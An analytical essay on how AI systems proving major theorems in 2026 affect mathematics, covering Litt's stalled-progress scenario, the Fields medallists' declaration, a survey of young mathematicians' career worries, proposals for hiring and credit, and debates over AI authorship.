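In August, OpenAI invited mathematicians to discuss the future of their subject. About 40 people attended, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. For the sake of discussion, they assumed that AI would become much better at mathematics than people. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to describe a future that everyone would like to avoid, and Litt told a story in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI is superhuman. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) stresses that the story is not a prediction. He is an optimist by nature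 and thinks mathematicians will find a way to adapt.

By August, mathematicians were posting many more papers, with an especially steep rise in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. But activity was falling on MathOverflow, a website where researchers answer each other's questions. It had been declining slowly for years as people moved to chat services such as Discord, but Litt thinks AI caused much of the drop since the start of 2025. People were posting fewer questions and fewer answers. He also found no increase in answers to old, hard questions, which experts might have had more time for if AI were only handling the easy ones.

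These numbers could also mean that mathematicians now get answers faster in private. That helps the person asking, but a public answer also helps everyone who later searches for the same thing, and another expert may correct it or notice a connection.

Litt also noticed that different people and models kept solving the same problems. Three groups proved Feige's conjecture almost simultaneously with very similar arguments, and two of them disclosed that AI had found the result. The conjecture says that if $n$ independent random amounts are never negative and average at most 1 each, their total is below $n + 1$ with probability at least $1/e$, or about 37%. Ten lottery tickets that each pay 11 coins with probability 1/11 come close to this limit. Their total is below 11 only if every ticket loses, which has probability $(10/11)^{10}$, or about 39%.

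The same thing has since happened with a much bigger result, that VP and VNP are different. Aaronson noted in November that Anthropic released a proof and OpenAI released its own later the same day.

Mathematicians made simultaneous discoveries long before AI. Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem in 1896. Each had to work out the ideas himself, so mathematics gained two experts. In Litt's view, a duplicate AI proof adds little beyond the cost of running the model, because anyone with a similar model could have produced it.

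In Litt's version of 2027, universities still reward people for publishing papers and settling conjectures, so the best way to get ahead is to play "the slot machine for conjectures". A mathematician asks an AI agent to choose some conjectures, try to prove them and check the results. This can produce several short papers a day if the mathematician cares about correctness, and far more if not. Litt says people were already doing both in August. The mathematician gains no expertise, and nobody reads most of the papers.

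Binder's rough figures show how strong the temptation is. A full-time researcher working by hand can write two or three papers a year, while a $20,000 grant would pay for about ten AI solutions, including the cost of failed attempts. arXiv's cap, introduced after Litt's talk, still allows 24 papers a year.

The damage to conversation among mathematicians may be more serious. A model can nearly reconstruct a whole paper from a few key ideas, and AI finished solving some problems soon after people had done deep work on them. Anyone who describes an unfinished project therefore risks having a listener use AI to finish it first. Several colleagues had told Litt that, for this reason, they were no longer willing to discuss work in progress.

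Their caution makes sense even if almost everyone is honest. Suppose 50 people attend a talk, and each independently has a 1% chance of giving the speaker's idea to a model and publishing first. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

If speakers respond by talking only about finished work, they lose the experts' questions that used to catch mistakes early, and the audience hears about new ideas much later.

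In the story, things improve in 2028, when AI can translate papers into Lean cheaply and well. The translations expose many mistakes in the literature, and AI repairs them. Some of this is already happening. Anthropic, for example, has produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Litt doubts that people will always have to check the formal statements, because he expects models to become good at that too. He worries that a Lean proof may differ from the written one in ways that go unnoticed, so readers can trust a paper's theorems but not its ideas. Bastounis and colleagues have since found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes.

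In one scenario, from 2029 models start to do everything mathematicians do now, including building theories and posing conjectures. People do "lab science" with AI agents and perhaps choose which questions get computing power, while the profession still rewards papers. Litt asks who is engaging with all this work, and how mathematicians are training the next generation.

Whether progress has stalled at this point depends on how one measures it. There are more theorems than ever, and AI systems might be building on each other's work very productively, but people's understanding of that work has stalled. Someone who cares only about true theorems, or about their use in engineering, could see the same story as a success.

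If the story were coming true, people would explain, simplify or use a shrinking share of new theorems and give fewer talks about unfinished work. Both would be worth measuring. So far, Litt's graphs and his colleagues' remarks fit the beginning of the story, but there is little sign of its end. Experts worked through the partial Riemann result in less than two weeks, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams improved the 3SUM proof. But these were among the year's most important results, and a stall would probably start with ordinary ones.

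### What happens when theorems become cheap?

Litt's story depends on universities continuing to reward papers. In an April essay subtitled "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it", David Bessis had explained why the profession rewards them and why that is a problem.

Bessis distinguishes two versions of mathematics. "Official math" is the formal system, in which people derive theorems from axioms. "Secret math" is the human side, which includes the reasons people invented that system and the mental techniques they use to develop intuition for it. The subtitle makes sense if AI takes over official math while secret math still has to happen in people's heads. But the public sees only official math, and may conclude that mathematicians have nothing left to do. Bessis had always known that the public misunderstood mathematics, but had never expected this to threaten the field's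 existence.

A well-known puzzle shows the difference. If you remove two opposite corner squares from a chessboard, can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the remaining 62? A program can try every arrangement and report that the answer is no. A person can get the same answer by looking at the colours. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but each domino covers one of each.

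Both methods prove the same theorem, so someone paying for theorems would pay the same for either, but only the second gives the reader an idea to use on other boards. The hard part of the human proof is thinking of the colours, and the rest takes one sentence.

Bessis describes his second-best theorem in similar terms. It belongs to Garside theory, which grew out of the study of braids. The proof takes only a few pages, and he knew the theorem was true as soon as he thought of it. He found it hard to sense that there should be "something like" this theorem and to find definitions that made it easy to express.

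He jokes that under the profession's unwritten rules, "definitions are worth zero points, expository work counts negative" and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He quotes the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who considered exposition work for "second-rate minds", but prefers the view of the Fields medallist Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding".

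"Zero points" is an exaggeration. Bessis himself mentions Jean-Pierre Serre's paper on coherent sheaves, which mathematicians admire largely for the new framework it gave them. But Serre had already won a Fields Medal when the paper appeared, so he risked much less than a young mathematician with a promising definition and no hard theorem.

Rewarding people for proving theorems used to work reasonably well because, as Ngô Bảo Châu said, they needed understanding to prove them. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 applicants for university jobs understand their subject deeply, and that half of those 300 have proved a hard theorem, compared with 5% of the other 700. Then 185 applicants (150 + 35) have proved a hard theorem, and 81% of them understand their subject deeply.

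Now suppose everyone uses AI, and hard theorems appear on the CVs of 90% of the people with deep understanding and 80% of the rest. That makes 270 + 560 = 830 people, of whom 33% have deep understanding. The university would do almost as well by choosing applicants at random. These numbers are invented, but they show how a good signal can become nearly useless even though people with deep understanding are still more likely to prove hard theorems.

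The obvious response is to reward something other than proofs. Braverman argues that deciding what has value is part of a mathematician's job, and that nobody should be embarrassed about "moving the goalposts". If someone discovered how to make gold, its price would collapse, and nobody would blame appraisers for valuing it less. Similarly, mathematicians can value a proof less when proofs become easy to produce.

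When mathematicians talk about AI, they still value results as they did before it. Alex Kontorovich said in response to the October release that if a human had done it, "it would be an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

Etingof and Gerovitch propose that mathematicians abandon the "ownership culture", in which a career depends on being first and on a list of publications. Hiring committees would instead give more weight to talks, discussions, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work. This is a good idea because someone who doesn't understand a proof will struggle to answer an expert's questions about it. But a committee can skim the publication lists of 300 applicants in a day, whereas talking to each for an hour would take more than seven working weeks. The proposal also favors people who think quickly in front of strangers.

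Society might instead conclude that it no longer needs research mathematicians. Braverman thinks outside critics rarely argue this seriously, and that mathematicians worry about it more than the critics do. He estimates that the United States has roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians, so abolishing their jobs would save little money. He also expects the practical need for mathematical training to continue, because people must be able to follow quantitative arguments to stay in charge of the machines that produce them.

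If the reward system were failing, universities would be hiring people who can't explain their own papers. It is too early to tell whether this is happening, because a full hiring season hasn't passed since the October release. The secrecy Litt describes is an earlier sign, because people hide their ideas when they expect someone else to be rewarded for them. Some researchers are trying to change the system. According to Aaronson's introduction to Braverman's essay, Rocco Servedio, Ran Canetti and Yuval Rabani are surveying theoretical computer scientists on how FOCS, one of the field's two main conferences, should evolve.

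### Could mathematics survive as chess has?

Chess and Go are encouraging examples for mathematics, because people still play both even though computers have long been better at them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) looks back on AlphaGo as the first sign of the events of 2026.

An essay in Boston Review mocks a cruder comparison that circulates among mathematicians: AI solved Go, and Go and mathematics are both games, so AI will solve mathematics. The argument is invalid because two games can differ in every way that matters.

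The argument also misuses the word "solved". Solving a game means working out the result of perfect play. Jonathan Schaeffer's team did this for checkers in 2007 and found that the result is a draw. Programs play Go far better than people do, but nobody knows who would win a perfect game on a full-sized board. The argument's conclusion could still be true, and AI has solved far more mathematics this year than most people expected.

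Binder pointed out a different weakness in the hopeful comparison with chess, which is that people can always play another game, whereas a theorem stays proved. Another difference is that chess professionals can earn a living because people enjoy watching other people play, while universities and governments pay mathematicians to teach and to discover things.

Some kinds of chess have done better than others. When players meet at a board, officials watch them and they can't easily consult a computer unnoticed, so the contest is still between people. In correspondence chess, players send each other moves from home over weeks or months. The international federation lets them use computers, and nearly every top-level game now ends in a draw.

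A mathematics paper is much more like correspondence chess, because the author works in private for months and readers can't see who did the thinking. The talks and oral examinations that Etingof and Gerovitch propose would make a mathematical career more like chess at a board, because people could still show what they understand. They wouldn't bring back the experience of proving a theorem that nobody else could.

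### Who decides what mathematics is for?

On September 11, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration on using open problems to test AI. Tao (2026) explains in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the declaration came out of a week of discussions among the original signatories, who thought the matter too urgent for wider consultation. Within a week, more than 7,000 people had signed, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

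The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems. They object that companies treat these problems as a benchmark, whereas mathematicians use them as a means to understanding. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 sets out their reasoning in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). Famous problems are landmarks, and solving one has usually meant finding a new insight or method. Other mathematicians then discuss and simplify the idea until students can learn it, which may take decades or even centuries.

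A company that wants a high score does not need those later steps. The medallists warn that companies may destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop if they produce verdicts of "true" or "false" faster and faster. They also point out that teachers set problems to develop the abilities students need for research, not because anyone needs the answers.

This is close to Bessis's argument, but the medallists blame the companies. They are right that AI companies have turned a rough measure of understanding into a target, but mathematicians did so first. A solution to a Millennium problem is good publicity for OpenAI largely because mathematicians spent years telling the public how important those problems were and offered a million dollars for each.

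The companies' motives are also in dispute. The mathematician Sarah Hart suspects that they chose mathematics for the same reason an earlier generation chose chess, because people regard it as the ultimate intellectual challenge. In *Reports of my death have been exaggerated*, Hart (2026) thinks they want to attract investors and discourage regulation. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told The Philadelphia Inquirer that mathematics is "a proxy for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence." Both explanations could be true, and in either case a company has little reason to keep working on a problem after its model has solved it, when the work of digesting the proof begins.

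Mathematicians have traditionally chosen their own questions. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes this freedom as a key source of the discipline's strength. Someone who has spent years in a subject often knows which question would teach them the most, even if it isn't the most famous one.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In his response, published by Proofs and Prompts, he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed, as when mathematicians came to accept symbolic calculation, computer-assisted proofs and the enormous classification of finite simple groups. He thinks it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI proof, and that this isn't necessarily bad.

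Nguyen's history is a good answer to the claim that an AI proof can never become part of mathematics. It doesn't really answer the medallists, whose main complaint is about who sets the goals and the pace. Mathematicians themselves chose to classify the finite simple groups, and they spent decades on it. The mathematical community also needs time for each proof, and OpenAI was about to release results on 372 problems in one day.

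### The Association for Human Mathematics

The day after the declaration, the Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced its founding. Its main goal is to protect mathematics and mathematicians "from the jaws of AI companies". Members publicly promise not to work for AI companies and not to publish AI-generated text. They can also promise to avoid AI in their core mathematical work. Working groups will propose policies on teaching, hiring and journals. The Association accuses the industry of using mathematics to advertise its products without regard for the consequences.

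The Association for Human Mathematics responded to the October release in its *Statements* (2026). It begins its case with "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The Association rejects OpenAI's view that the release advances mathematics, calls the release "a demonstration of power", and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. It also accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own advisers. According to the Association, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence had opened its first statement by saying that companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models.

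Aaronson replied on October 9 that the sentence about not asking had been widely mocked. He imagined Hardy questioning the self-taught Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan about who had wanted all those bizarre identities. Aaronson supports pressuring AI companies, especially over the safety of AI in general, but he considers it untenable to demand that "no one should spoil our fun" by solving open problems with AI. He argues that this demand serves mathematicians' careers without clearly benefiting the public, and that anyone, even a hated corporation, is free to try to solve a mathematical problem. Nobody could enforce the demand, because anyone with a subscription will soon have the same abilities.

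Aaronson is right that nobody needs permission to prove a theorem, but the comparison with Ramanujan leaves out the scale of OpenAI's release. Ramanujan sent Hardy a few pages of results and asked for an opinion, while OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, many of them badly written, that experts in the affected subjects could hardly ignore.

The Association says that the norms of research keep mathematics trustworthy and in the public interest, and that OpenAI disregarded them. It doesn't say that AI spoils mathematicians' fun, which is the argument Aaronson attacks. The Association's argument is better, but it supports a narrower conclusion. A company could keep solving problems and respect those norms by writing papers that people can follow, citing earlier work and releasing results at a pace that experts can handle.

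The two sides also give different accounts of the advisers' role. Aaronson says OpenAI released the results on the recommendation of its advisory group, whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. Both accounts could be accurate. Advisers who would have preferred OpenAI not to test such problems might still recommend publishing the results once they existed. Otherwise, people would keep working on problems the company had secretly solved.

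If companies were taking over the direction of mathematics, mathematicians would choose subjects according to what the companies were doing. They might avoid a subject that a company is about to work on, or favour questions whose answers a program can check. Duminil-Copin's reaction suggests that some people will have to change direction, although one person's distress can't show how many.

So far, though, the companies have mostly pursued problems that mathematicians posed and long ago judged important, such as the Riemann hypothesis, the Jacobian conjecture and the problems on Binder's list. The companies have controlled when the answers arrive and in what form. They would have far more influence if they also began to choose the questions, which could happen once their models run short of famous problems to solve.

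## What happens to the careers of young mathematicians?

Most of the young mathematicians who answered a survey this autumn had become less likely to stay in academic research. It is too early to know how many will leave, or whether universities will hire fewer of them. But choosing whom to hire is already harder, because a list of papers is now much weaker evidence that someone is good at mathematics.

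Most of the best-known people in this debate have permanent jobs. On December 1, the San Francisco radio station KQED hosted two graduate students, Hanna Mularczyk of MIT and Henry Bosch of Stanford, alongside Steven Strogatz, a Cornell professor who has written popular books about mathematics. The host, Alexis Madrigal, opened the programme, *Has AI Changed the Field of Mathematics Forever?*, by saying that the field was "in turmoil", according to the station's computer-generated transcript. The programme was about what mathematics means to the guests, how AI is changing that, and whether human mathematicians still have a place.

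Strogatz described his fear in October, in Radiolab's *Math Vs Machine*. In less than four years he had watched AI go from failing at basic arithmetic to solving problems that baffle the best mathematicians, and he wondered whether people were running out of time to understand the world. Many graduate students share that fear, but they also need to know whether they will find jobs. Mularczyk helped survey 268 graduate students and slightly older colleagues.

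### What the survey found

The survey began as a questionnaire for mathematics students at MIT, whose answers went into an open letter to their department. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) ran a second, wider version, reported in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, using an online form open from September 17 to October 8. They asked colleagues at other universities to send the form to their departments, and it also spread through group chats at conferences. Answers came from nearly 60 institutions. About 85% of respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, researchers in temporary jobs after their doctorates. Most respondents were in the United States and worked in pure mathematics.

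The questions covered job plans, motivation, the use of AI and the long-term health of the field. The table combines figures from Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*.

| Question | More common answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has your chance of staying in academic mathematics changed in the last couple of months? | Lower: 69.9% | Higher: 9% |
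| Will AI make it harder or easier to get a tenure-track job? | Harder: 76.3% | Easier: 6.9% |
| Has AI made you more or less motivated to do research? | Less: 76.5% | More: 10% |
| If you use AI for research, do you enjoy it? | No: 54.8% | Yes: 31% |

Also, 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI. Radar Digital reports that 8%, only about 20 people, had decided to change course, while 56% were undecided.

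Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an "informal temperature check" and warn against using it to say what mathematicians in general believe. Worried people may have been more likely to respond. If people whose chance of staying had fallen were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, a true share of 54% would produce the survey's 70%. If they were three times as likely, a true share of 44% would produce it. The survey also missed anyone who had already left mathematics and had very few respondents outside North America and Europe.

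Its timing probably had the opposite effect. Nearly everyone responded before OpenAI's October release, and all responded before the Riemann proof, so the same people might be gloomier now.

The question behind the 69.9% figure was also vaguer than the headlines suggest. It didn't mention AI, and graduate students often lose interest in academic careers for other reasons. AI is the most likely explanation, though, since a similar share blamed it for their loss of motivation. The figure shows that many people have doubts, but not how many will leave, because someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% would give the same answer as someone whose chance fell from 60% to 10%.

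### Working with AI without enjoying it

Of the respondents who described how they use AI, 85% use it to search the literature, 68% to look for errors and 54% to prove specific results, but only 13% have had it write complete proofs.

Some young mathematicians are enthusiastic about AI. One respondent can now get questions about a paper answered without waiting to meet an adviser. Another gets stuck less often thanks to an "endless stream of suggestions", but has missed a few obvious observations because the AI didn't suggest them. This person finds it hard to look for a sixth idea when five are already on the screen.

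Competition can push people to use a tool they dislike. One respondent would strongly prefer never to use AI for mathematics but feels pressure to keep up with those who do, and would happily follow a field-wide rule against it. Suppose two applicants each write two papers a year. If one starts to write six with AI, the other looks lazy. If both write six, neither gains an advantage, both may enjoy their work less, and neither can safely stop unless the other does too.

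Keeping up also costs money. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that 62% of the 181 respondents who answered a question about paying for AI subscriptions said they paid themselves. About 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on ChatGPT Pro, or $2,400 a year, which is a lot for a student living on a stipend.

Several respondents had already lost work to AI. One said that collaborators' papers had been "killed" when AI results on the same questions came out. Another's project had stalled for weeks because of a relevant AI-generated paper that none of its human authors could explain clearly. In a third case, a research group told a visiting graduate student about an unfinished problem it had agreed to solve mostly without AI. The student later sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof without warning anyone. Litt had heard in August that colleagues feared exactly this. Some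 respondents now leave open problems and future directions out of their papers, although newcomers to a field often find their first problem among them.

### Where will beginners learn?

Doctoral students usually start with small problems from an adviser and learn from failed attempts which approaches are likely to work. AI is especially good at many of these problems. In *《模型一代》一文爆火，为什么年轻人是受AI冲击影响最大的人群*, 严肃的人口学八卦 (2026) argues that established mathematicians can use AI to extend judgment they already have, while beginners may lose the exercises that build it. The essay contrasts the survey with the optimism of Charles Fefferman, 77, who expects AI to make researchers bolder because they can quickly test ideas that once seemed too unlikely to be worth the effort.

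One survey respondent suggests giving students suitable projects even if ChatGPT could do them. The respondent's own first paper came from a tedious calculation that an older student needed. The work taught the respondent a lot, and the older student became a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. Exercises can be useful without being new, just as piano students can practise on published pieces. But students also need something to show future employers, and a paper that AI could have written in an hour may no longer impress them.

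Some advisers are making things worse. Respondents describe professors who told students to ask AI when the students wanted help from a person. Several professors had sent one respondent AI-generated proofs to check, which the respondent found insulting because it turned a collaborator into a "machine checker".

DeepTech reports that more than half of respondents would not want a career in which digesting proofs was the main creative task. Some senior mathematicians have that role in mind for them. Respondents nevertheless ranked understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty above solving problems as reasons for doing mathematics. One respondent reconciles these preferences by comparing an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Someone can cross it safely without having touched the valley walls or knowing why the bridge had to be there. This respondent sees finding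 the way as part of coming to understand the mathematics.

Others doubt that anyone will pay large numbers of people to explain proofs, and point out that the idea comes mostly from tenured professors.

### How hiring has worked

In the United States, a young mathematician normally finishes a doctorate, spends a few years as a postdoc and then competes for one of a few tenure-track jobs, which can become permanent. Applicants send a list of papers, a plan for future research and several letters from mathematicians who know their work. The German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann said that until late August, hiring and promotion still depended mainly on who had proved a theorem first.

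Priority was convenient for committees because they could compare strangers without understanding their work in detail. The journal had judged the paper, and its date showed who had been first. Like Ngô Bảo Châu, Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, thinks AI has broken the link between proving deep theorems and thinking deeply. (She still encourages students to enter the field, according to KQED's *Is Math a Canary in the AI Coal Mine?*)

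The damage is greater for young mathematicians. A professor who proved a hard theorem in 2015 clearly didn't get it from a language model, but someone who finishes a doctorate in 2027 may have no papers from before AI could do research. One respondent asks how a committee will "know that I'm smart if an AI can replicate my papers". People who avoid AI also can't easily prove it, and one of them expects readers to assume that everyone uses it.

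Recommendation letters should lose less of their value than papers as evidence of a student's ability. An adviser who has watched a student think at a blackboard for five years knows things that a publication list can't show. But letters have always favoured students with famous advisers, whose praise counts for more. They also depend on how much time adviser and student spend together, so an adviser who sends a student to ChatGPT with every question will have less to write about.

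### Judging people by talking to them

Etingof and Gerovitch want hiring committees to rely on talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring. These differ a lot in the resources they require and in how easy it is to cheat in them.

| Method | What a committee can learn | Main cost | How a candidate could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | Whether the candidate can explain a result | An hour for the audience, plus travel | Rehearse a talk and answers that AI wrote |
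| Discussion | How the candidate approaches an unfamiliar problem | Several hours with an expert in the same area | On a video call, read suggestions from AI off-screen |
| Oral examination | Whether the candidate has mastered the basics | A panel and questions of equal difficulty | Get the questions from earlier candidates |
| Mentoring | Whether the candidate helps others to learn | Months of observation | Take on only strong students |

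A good examiner can learn a lot from a short question. Suppose a candidate states the theorem that a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, including both ends, reaches a largest value. The examiner asks what happens if the ends are left out. A candidate who understands the theorem will quickly see that it fails, because $f(x) = x$ gets as close to 1 as you like but never reaches it. One who has only memorized the proof may not know which step needs the ends. The examiner can then ask about a function with a jump, and keep going until the candidate runs out of answers.

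A department could give out the questions a day in advance to help candidates who think slowly or are speaking a second language, but then candidates could use AI to answer them. It could instead let candidates think for a day in a supervised room, which would be fairer but more expensive and rather unpleasant.

The time needed for interviews depends on how many applicants get one. If a committee invites 15 of its 300 applicants and two professors spend a day with each, the interviews take 30 working days of professors' time. That is reasonable for a job that may last 30 years. But the committee will still have rejected the other 285 on the weak evidence of their papers and letters.

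One survey respondent suggests that journals should refuse a paper unless the author submits a video lecture explaining it. Hiring committees could likewise ask applicants for a video in the first round. Ten minutes from each of 300 applicants comes to 50 hours of video, or ten hours each if a committee of five splits them. An applicant could read out a script written by AI, but would risk being exposed in a later live interview. The videos would at least give people with few papers a chance to be noticed.

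Mathematicians have competed for jobs in person before. *Math after AI* recalls that in sixteenth-century Italy they won positions through equation-solving duels. A typical challenge might have been to solve

$$x^3 + 6x = 20.$$

The answer here is 2, as anyone can check, but few people knew a general method for solving equations of this kind. Someone who knew one could keep winning duels as long as rivals didn't learn it, so mathematicians kept their formulas secret. Rewarding the first person to publish gave them a reason to share their formulas.

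Candidates would have nothing to hide in an oral examination on known mathematics, but discussing their unfinished research might bring the secrecy back, because a listener can now give their ideas to an AI model. Committees that want candidates to speak freely should probably promise to keep such discussions confidential.

### Subtracting what AI could have done

Qi Guo, an associate professor at Renmin University of China, proposes in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) that reviewers give no credit for anything standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. An author would still earn credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, inventing a concept, organizing a theory or taking responsibility for the result.

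Authors would disclose what they used AI for, such as searching the literature, repairing a proof or drafting text. Guo rejects AI detectors because nobody can reliably tell from a paper's style whether its author used AI. A committee wouldn't need to catch authors who lie, because Guo would apply the same subtraction to every paper. An author would gain nothing by hiding that AI proved a routine lemma, since the lemma earns no credit either way.

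The committee would have difficulty deciding what AI "could reproduce". A model that would probably fail to prove a paper's main lemma in one attempt may well succeed if given 100, so the committee would have to fix the number of attempts in advance. It would also have to decide how much of the paper to include in the prompt. If the prompt contains the author's new definition, the model may find the proof easy, although the definition was the hard part.

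The baseline also changes with every new model. A proof that no system could find in 2025 may take an hour in 2027, and it would be unfair to take away the author's credit afterwards. Committees could test each paper with the tools that existed when it first appeared, but then they would need to keep old models available. At Binder's rough average of $110 for an AI solution, one attempt at five papers from each of 300 applicants would cost about $165,000, or about $8,000 for a shortlist of 15.

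Applicants could also cheat easily. If "standard" tools means the ones most people have, an applicant with access to a stronger model can submit its work, and the committee will mistake it for human insight. This would favour people with rich departments or friends at AI companies, and worsen the existing inequality in access.

The subtraction is even harsher for beginners. A student's first paper often consists of calculations and technical lemmas that AI can reproduce, so it would get almost no credit. That may be a fair estimate of what the paper adds to mathematics. But a committee hiring a 27-year-old is mostly judging what the person will do over the next 30 years, and someone who could do those calculations alone may be very promising. Guo's rule therefore seems better suited to awarding a prize for finished work than to choosing a postdoc.

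Yates (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, argues more broadly that mathematicians should rethink how they reward expertise and how they judge which questions and answers matter, putting people back at the centre. Guo and Yates would both give less credit for simply getting an answer, but Guo would credit what a machine can't do, while Yates starts from what people find important.

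Judging importance adds little work, because committees already do it, and it doesn't depend on what the latest AI model can do. A beautiful explanation could earn credit even if AI could have produced something similar. But committees may start to treat whatever interests their friends as important, and applicants can use AI to write a persuasive account of why their work matters. A live discussion would help, since the committee could ask why the candidate chose one question and rejected another. So Yates's approach works best combined with Etingof and Gerovitch's proposals.

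### Jobs, admissions and money

No one can yet measure how AI has affected the number of jobs. Universities usually approve positions months before they advertise them, so most of this autumn's advertisements reflect decisions from before the October release. Most offers will come in early 2027. The effect on doctoral admissions can't be measured yet either, because students who apply this winter won't choose a university until spring.

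People considering a doctorate or looking for a postdoc are worried, and in late October a series of posts offered them advice and speculation. In one, an anonymous doctoral student asked who the new mathematicians would be. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut replied on the website Proofs and Prompts (2026). His piece, *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”*, urged professors to read the student's post because many students think the same way.

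Romero expects many of these people to leave, and calls the survey's result "what a dying field looks like". But mathematics has long trained more people for academic jobs than it can employ. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 people compete for 20 jobs, so each has a one in three chance. If 20 of them give up, universities can still fill every job, and the chance for those who remain rises to one in two. If the number of jobs also halves, their chance falls to one in four. A loss of interest therefore wouldn't immediately empty mathematics departments, but it could still do serious harm if the most talented people, who often have the best alternatives, left first.

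Whether jobs will disappear depends on what universities think they are paying for. One respondent fears that an administrator will compare a $40,000 postdoc with $2,000 of AI use for a professor and choose the AI. That may be rational if the university wants only theorems, but postdocs often teach as well, and somebody has to become the next generation of professors. DeepTech expects the demand for teaching to protect today's students and postdocs for a few years.

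Etingof and Gerovitch add that universities change slowly and that donors have permanently reserved some money for academic mathematics. They also note that people with mathematics doctorates have always done well outside universities, though this is less reassuring now that AI is getting better at those jobs too.

Sinisa Slijepcevic, a professor in Zagreb who also runs a company, is much more optimistic. *Letter to young mathematicians* (Slijepcevic, 2026) describes the upheaval as "creative destruction" that makes mathematicians more necessary than ever. Some survey respondents also think demand could rise, since somebody has to keep up with what AI produces. But the new work doesn't automatically come with salaries, and some of the people who check AI proofs are volunteers.

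Nearly 70% of respondents worry that research money will move to private AI companies. So far, the companies have announced support for researchers. In mid-October the Simons Foundation, which funds basic science, started a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to pay for workshops, the checking of AI-assisted results and work on professional standards. Anthropic also extended its free credits for researchers, and in November OpenAI expanded free access to as many as 200,000 academics.

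Free access should help the students who now pay for their own subscriptions, but none of this creates many jobs. Critics of the Simons programme said that $15 million would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs. That is about right, since the whole sum would fund 50 if each postdoc costs a university $150,000 a year with benefits and overheads. The programme isn't mainly for postdocs, though. The critics also complained that checking AI results helps the companies more than it helps young researchers.

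On November 13 the German Mathematical Society called on the whole profession to create better conditions for young researchers, who face the most pressure from evaluation. Most departments don't seem to have made much progress. More than half of the survey's respondents rated their own department's response to AI poorly, and one wanted "guidance instead of platitudes". Departments could at least tell applicants now how they will treat AI-assisted papers, which would take almost no effort.

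If mathematics jobs become scarcer next year, AI won't be the only possible cause, because public funding for American science was already shrinking. But if mathematics loses many more positions than subjects that depend on the same funding, and where AI has solved fewer famous problems, AI is probably part of the reason.

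## Who gets credit for AI proofs, and who controls the systems?

Mathematicians and AI companies haven't agreed on who should get credit for a proof that AI finds. OpenAI and Anthropic control the systems behind most of the year's strongest results, and they decide what to publish, when, and how much to reveal about how the results were produced. Anyone can check a proof written in Lean, but the check doesn't identify whose ideas went into the proof.

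### What an author's name is for

Readers use the name on a mathematics paper to know whom to credit, whom to blame if the proof is wrong and whom to ask when they don't understand a step. One person can usually fill all these roles, because whoever found the proof also understands it. When AI is used, one person may not be able to fill them all, because the model may have done most of the work of finding the proof and the person who releases it may be unable to explain it.

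Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which doesn't allow AI tools as authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper, as Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) explains. Pennock's *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI agents that do research on their own. According to Pennock, scientists who use these agents must supervise them, disclose the agents' contributions and answer questions about the research. The last duty is the hardest to meet for a proof like the Riemann one, since Alpöge can explain it only as far as he has understood it.

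### Three ways to sign a proof

On June 2, a working group of 16 people, most of them mathematicians, published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which reserves credit and responsibility for humans. Human authors are responsible for their arguments and citations even if a model wrote them. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, recalls in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that no other text as short as the declaration had involved so much debate.

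Even some supporters of the Leiden Declaration reject its rule that only humans can be authors. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney signed the declaration but commented that the rule is "already (!) unrealistic". Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write the declaration, reports in his post *mathematics is not rational really* that Timothy Gowers had not endorsed it and objected to the same passage. In *Quick clarification on authorship*, Harris accepts that the rule is a political position and doesn't follow from the meaning of the word "author".

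A profession can choose to credit only people as authors, just as the chess federation awards the grandmaster title only to people. This is a better defence of the rule than claiming that an AI author is impossible by definition. But the rule can mislead readers. If Claude had the decisive idea, a paper signed only by a person gives that person too much credit unless the text explains Claude's contribution.

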